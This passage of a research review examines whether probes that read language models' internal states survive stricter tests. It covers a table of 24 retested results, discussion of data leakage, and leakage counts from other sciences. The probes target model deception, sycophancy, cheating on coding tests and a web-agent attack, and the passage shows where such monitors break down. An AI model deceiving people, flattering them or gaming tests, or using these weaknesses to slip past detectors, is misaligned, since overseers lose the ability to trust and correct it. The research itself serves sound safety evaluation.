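| Deception, trained on contrasting instructions | von Klinski and colleagues: shared persona | 0.862 | 0.438 | Failed |
| Deception, trained on "Did you lie?" | von Klinski and colleagues: shared persona | 0.901 | 0.328 | Failed |
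| Deception, trained on answers to the same prompt | von Klinski and colleagues: shared persona | 0.906 | 0.901 | Held |
| Deception, trained on contrasting instructions | Cooney and colleagues: models trained to lie | 0.91 | 0.75 | Shrank |
| Deception, trained on instructed lies | Luikham: spontaneous lies | 1.000 | 0.918 | Shrank |
| Deception, five small models | A different deception data set | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.468 | Failed |
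| Sycophantic replies | *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*: word counts | 0.91 to 0.98 | Baseline 0.84 to 0.97 | Shrank |
| Sycophantic reasoning | Duszenko: word counts | 67.2% to 91.9% | Baseline 72.3% to 76.7% | Shrank |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Wang and colleagues: harmless rewrites | 99.0% to 99.5% | 20.6% to 26.4% | Failed |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Kazei: recent questions only, text baseline | 89.4% | 87.0%, baseline 77.4% | Held |
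| Clarifying questions | Jalal-Kamali: probe on another model | 0.866 | Baseline 0.72 | Held |
| Cheating on a coding test | Held-out conditions | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.49 to 0.52 | Failed |
| Correct reasoning | Bulut: within-item AUROC | 0.849 | 0.496 to 0.515 | Failed |
| Correct factual answers (TriviaQA) | Xi and colleagues: within-item AUROC | 0.948 | 0.743 | Shrank |
| Correct puzzle answers | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*: text classifier on pairs from the same puzzle | 71% | Baseline 76% | Failed |
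| Working code | Di Cicco: prompt length removed | 0.881 | 0.842 | Held |
| Corrupted arithmetic context | Goel and colleagues: versions of a problem kept together | Above 0.98 | Changed by at most 0.003 | Held |
| Breaches of regulations | Sadhu and colleagues: unseen rules | 0.962 | 0.956 | Held |
| Preferred reply, linear probe | Kirin: pairs kept together | 84.5% | 61.5% | Shrank |
| Preferred reply, neural network | Kirin: both orders | 95.2% | 64.7% | Shrank |
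| Attack on a web agent, banner | Li and colleagues: scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 | Failed |

Of the 24 results, seven held up, seven shrank and ten failed. Two further scores, from Kirin and Yen, rose when the researchers corrected the split, because the leak had pushed both scores below chance.

Six of the ten failures came from tests that broke the usual link between the label and the wording, format or source of the text. The effect of holding out items was more mixed. It made almost no difference to the probe for corrupted arithmetic, because every problem appeared with both labels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found only a small effect in probes for social bias, for a similar reason. Its prompts combine each marker of a social group with the same contexts. The paper recommends computing the score with both a random and a grouped split, since the gap between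 the two scores measures leakage with little extra computation.

### Has anyone counted systematically?

A literature search found no systematic count of how many probing papers use held-out items, text baselines or within-item tests. The closest is a survey in *Position* by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models. The papers appeared at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024.

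The survey found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model. It doesn't report how many used any of the three checks. The researchers compared the language model's answers with their own in only 25 cases, and 22 matched, so a count made this way could be off by several percentage points.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Eight said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. These answers concern explanation methods in general, though, and most respondents had used methods other than probes.

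*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested whether classifiers trained on six surface features of the text, such as its length, could predict the labels of common benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a collection of true and invented answers, but only 0.641 and 0.591 on two collections about whether one sentence follows from another. A high probe score on HaluEval QA therefore means little without a text baseline. The audit covered data sets rather than papers, so it doesn't show how many published probes relied on such features.

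### Leakage in other sciences

Researchers in other fields have been counting cases of leakage for longer. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews that had found errors in published uses of machine learning. They define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The reviews covered 17 fields and found 294 affected papers.

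"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" lists eight types of leakage, several of which resemble problems with probes. One is using data from the same people for training and testing, which corresponds to training and testing a probe on the same items. Another is giving the model an input that stands in for the answer, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. An instruction to lie stands in for the answer in the same way when a probe is meant to detect deception.

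Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. For 20 of the reviews it draws on, the list also gives the number of papers examined. Together, these reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%). The share ranged from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to every paper in the reviews of satellite imaging (17 papers) and family relations (15 papers).

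This percentage isn't an error rate for science either. Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same mistake and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published on AI Snake Oil, they suggest the true number of affected papers is far higher. On the other hand, reviewers may be more likely to examine fields where they already suspect problems, which would inflate the percentage.

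A leak can change a field's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of these compared complex models with logistic regression and claimed that the complex models were much better. All four contained leakage, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it. They note that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. The same is true of some errors in probe research, such as the wrongly set alarm threshold that Cooney and colleagues found in released code.

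The 55% figure does not apply to probes. Many of the affected papers had no separate test set, a basic mistake that is probably rare in probe studies. Probe data also have problems that hardly arise when a hospital predicts a disease, such as instructions that set the label.

### Why the table doesn't give a survival rate

Nobody chose the 24 results at random, so seven of 24 can't be taken as the share of published probe results that would survive. Researchers tend to retest a result when they suspect a fault, which makes failures more common in the table than in the literature. For example, Noël had two studies that disagreed, and Kirin had a probe with 21.75% accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

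Selection also biases the count the other way, towards results that held. Five of the seven that held come from researchers checking their own new probe in the paper that introduced it. Researchers whose probe fails the check may fix the data or never publish, so the failure doesn't appear in any table.

Outsiders can retest a result only if they have the data. Noël could reanalyse two studies because both had released their scores, and he argues that releasing them should count in the studies' favour. Manek's work underwent the harsher test partly because its release included the training questions and directions for models small enough to run on one graphics card. Most papers on such probes release less, so outsiders can't test whether their results would fail in the same way.

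The checks also range in severity from removing the effect of prompt length, which is a mild test, to comparing answers to the same question, which is a hard one. The probe that predicts working code passed the prompt-length check, but Di Cicco didn't try comparing answers to the same question, which would require a different design because the probe reads only the prompt. The trend with model size might not have passed the content-free control used on Manek's scores.

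The rows are also not independent. The contrasting-instruction method appears twice, once as "failed" and once as "shrank", and three rows use the same shared-persona test. Several outcomes are based on little data. The scrambled-banner result, for example, comes from 20 test tasks. A stricter definition of "held" would also change the totals.

To estimate the survival rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of probing papers, choose the checks in advance and apply all of them to every paper. Papers without usable data would need a separate category, because excluding them would reintroduce the selection problem.
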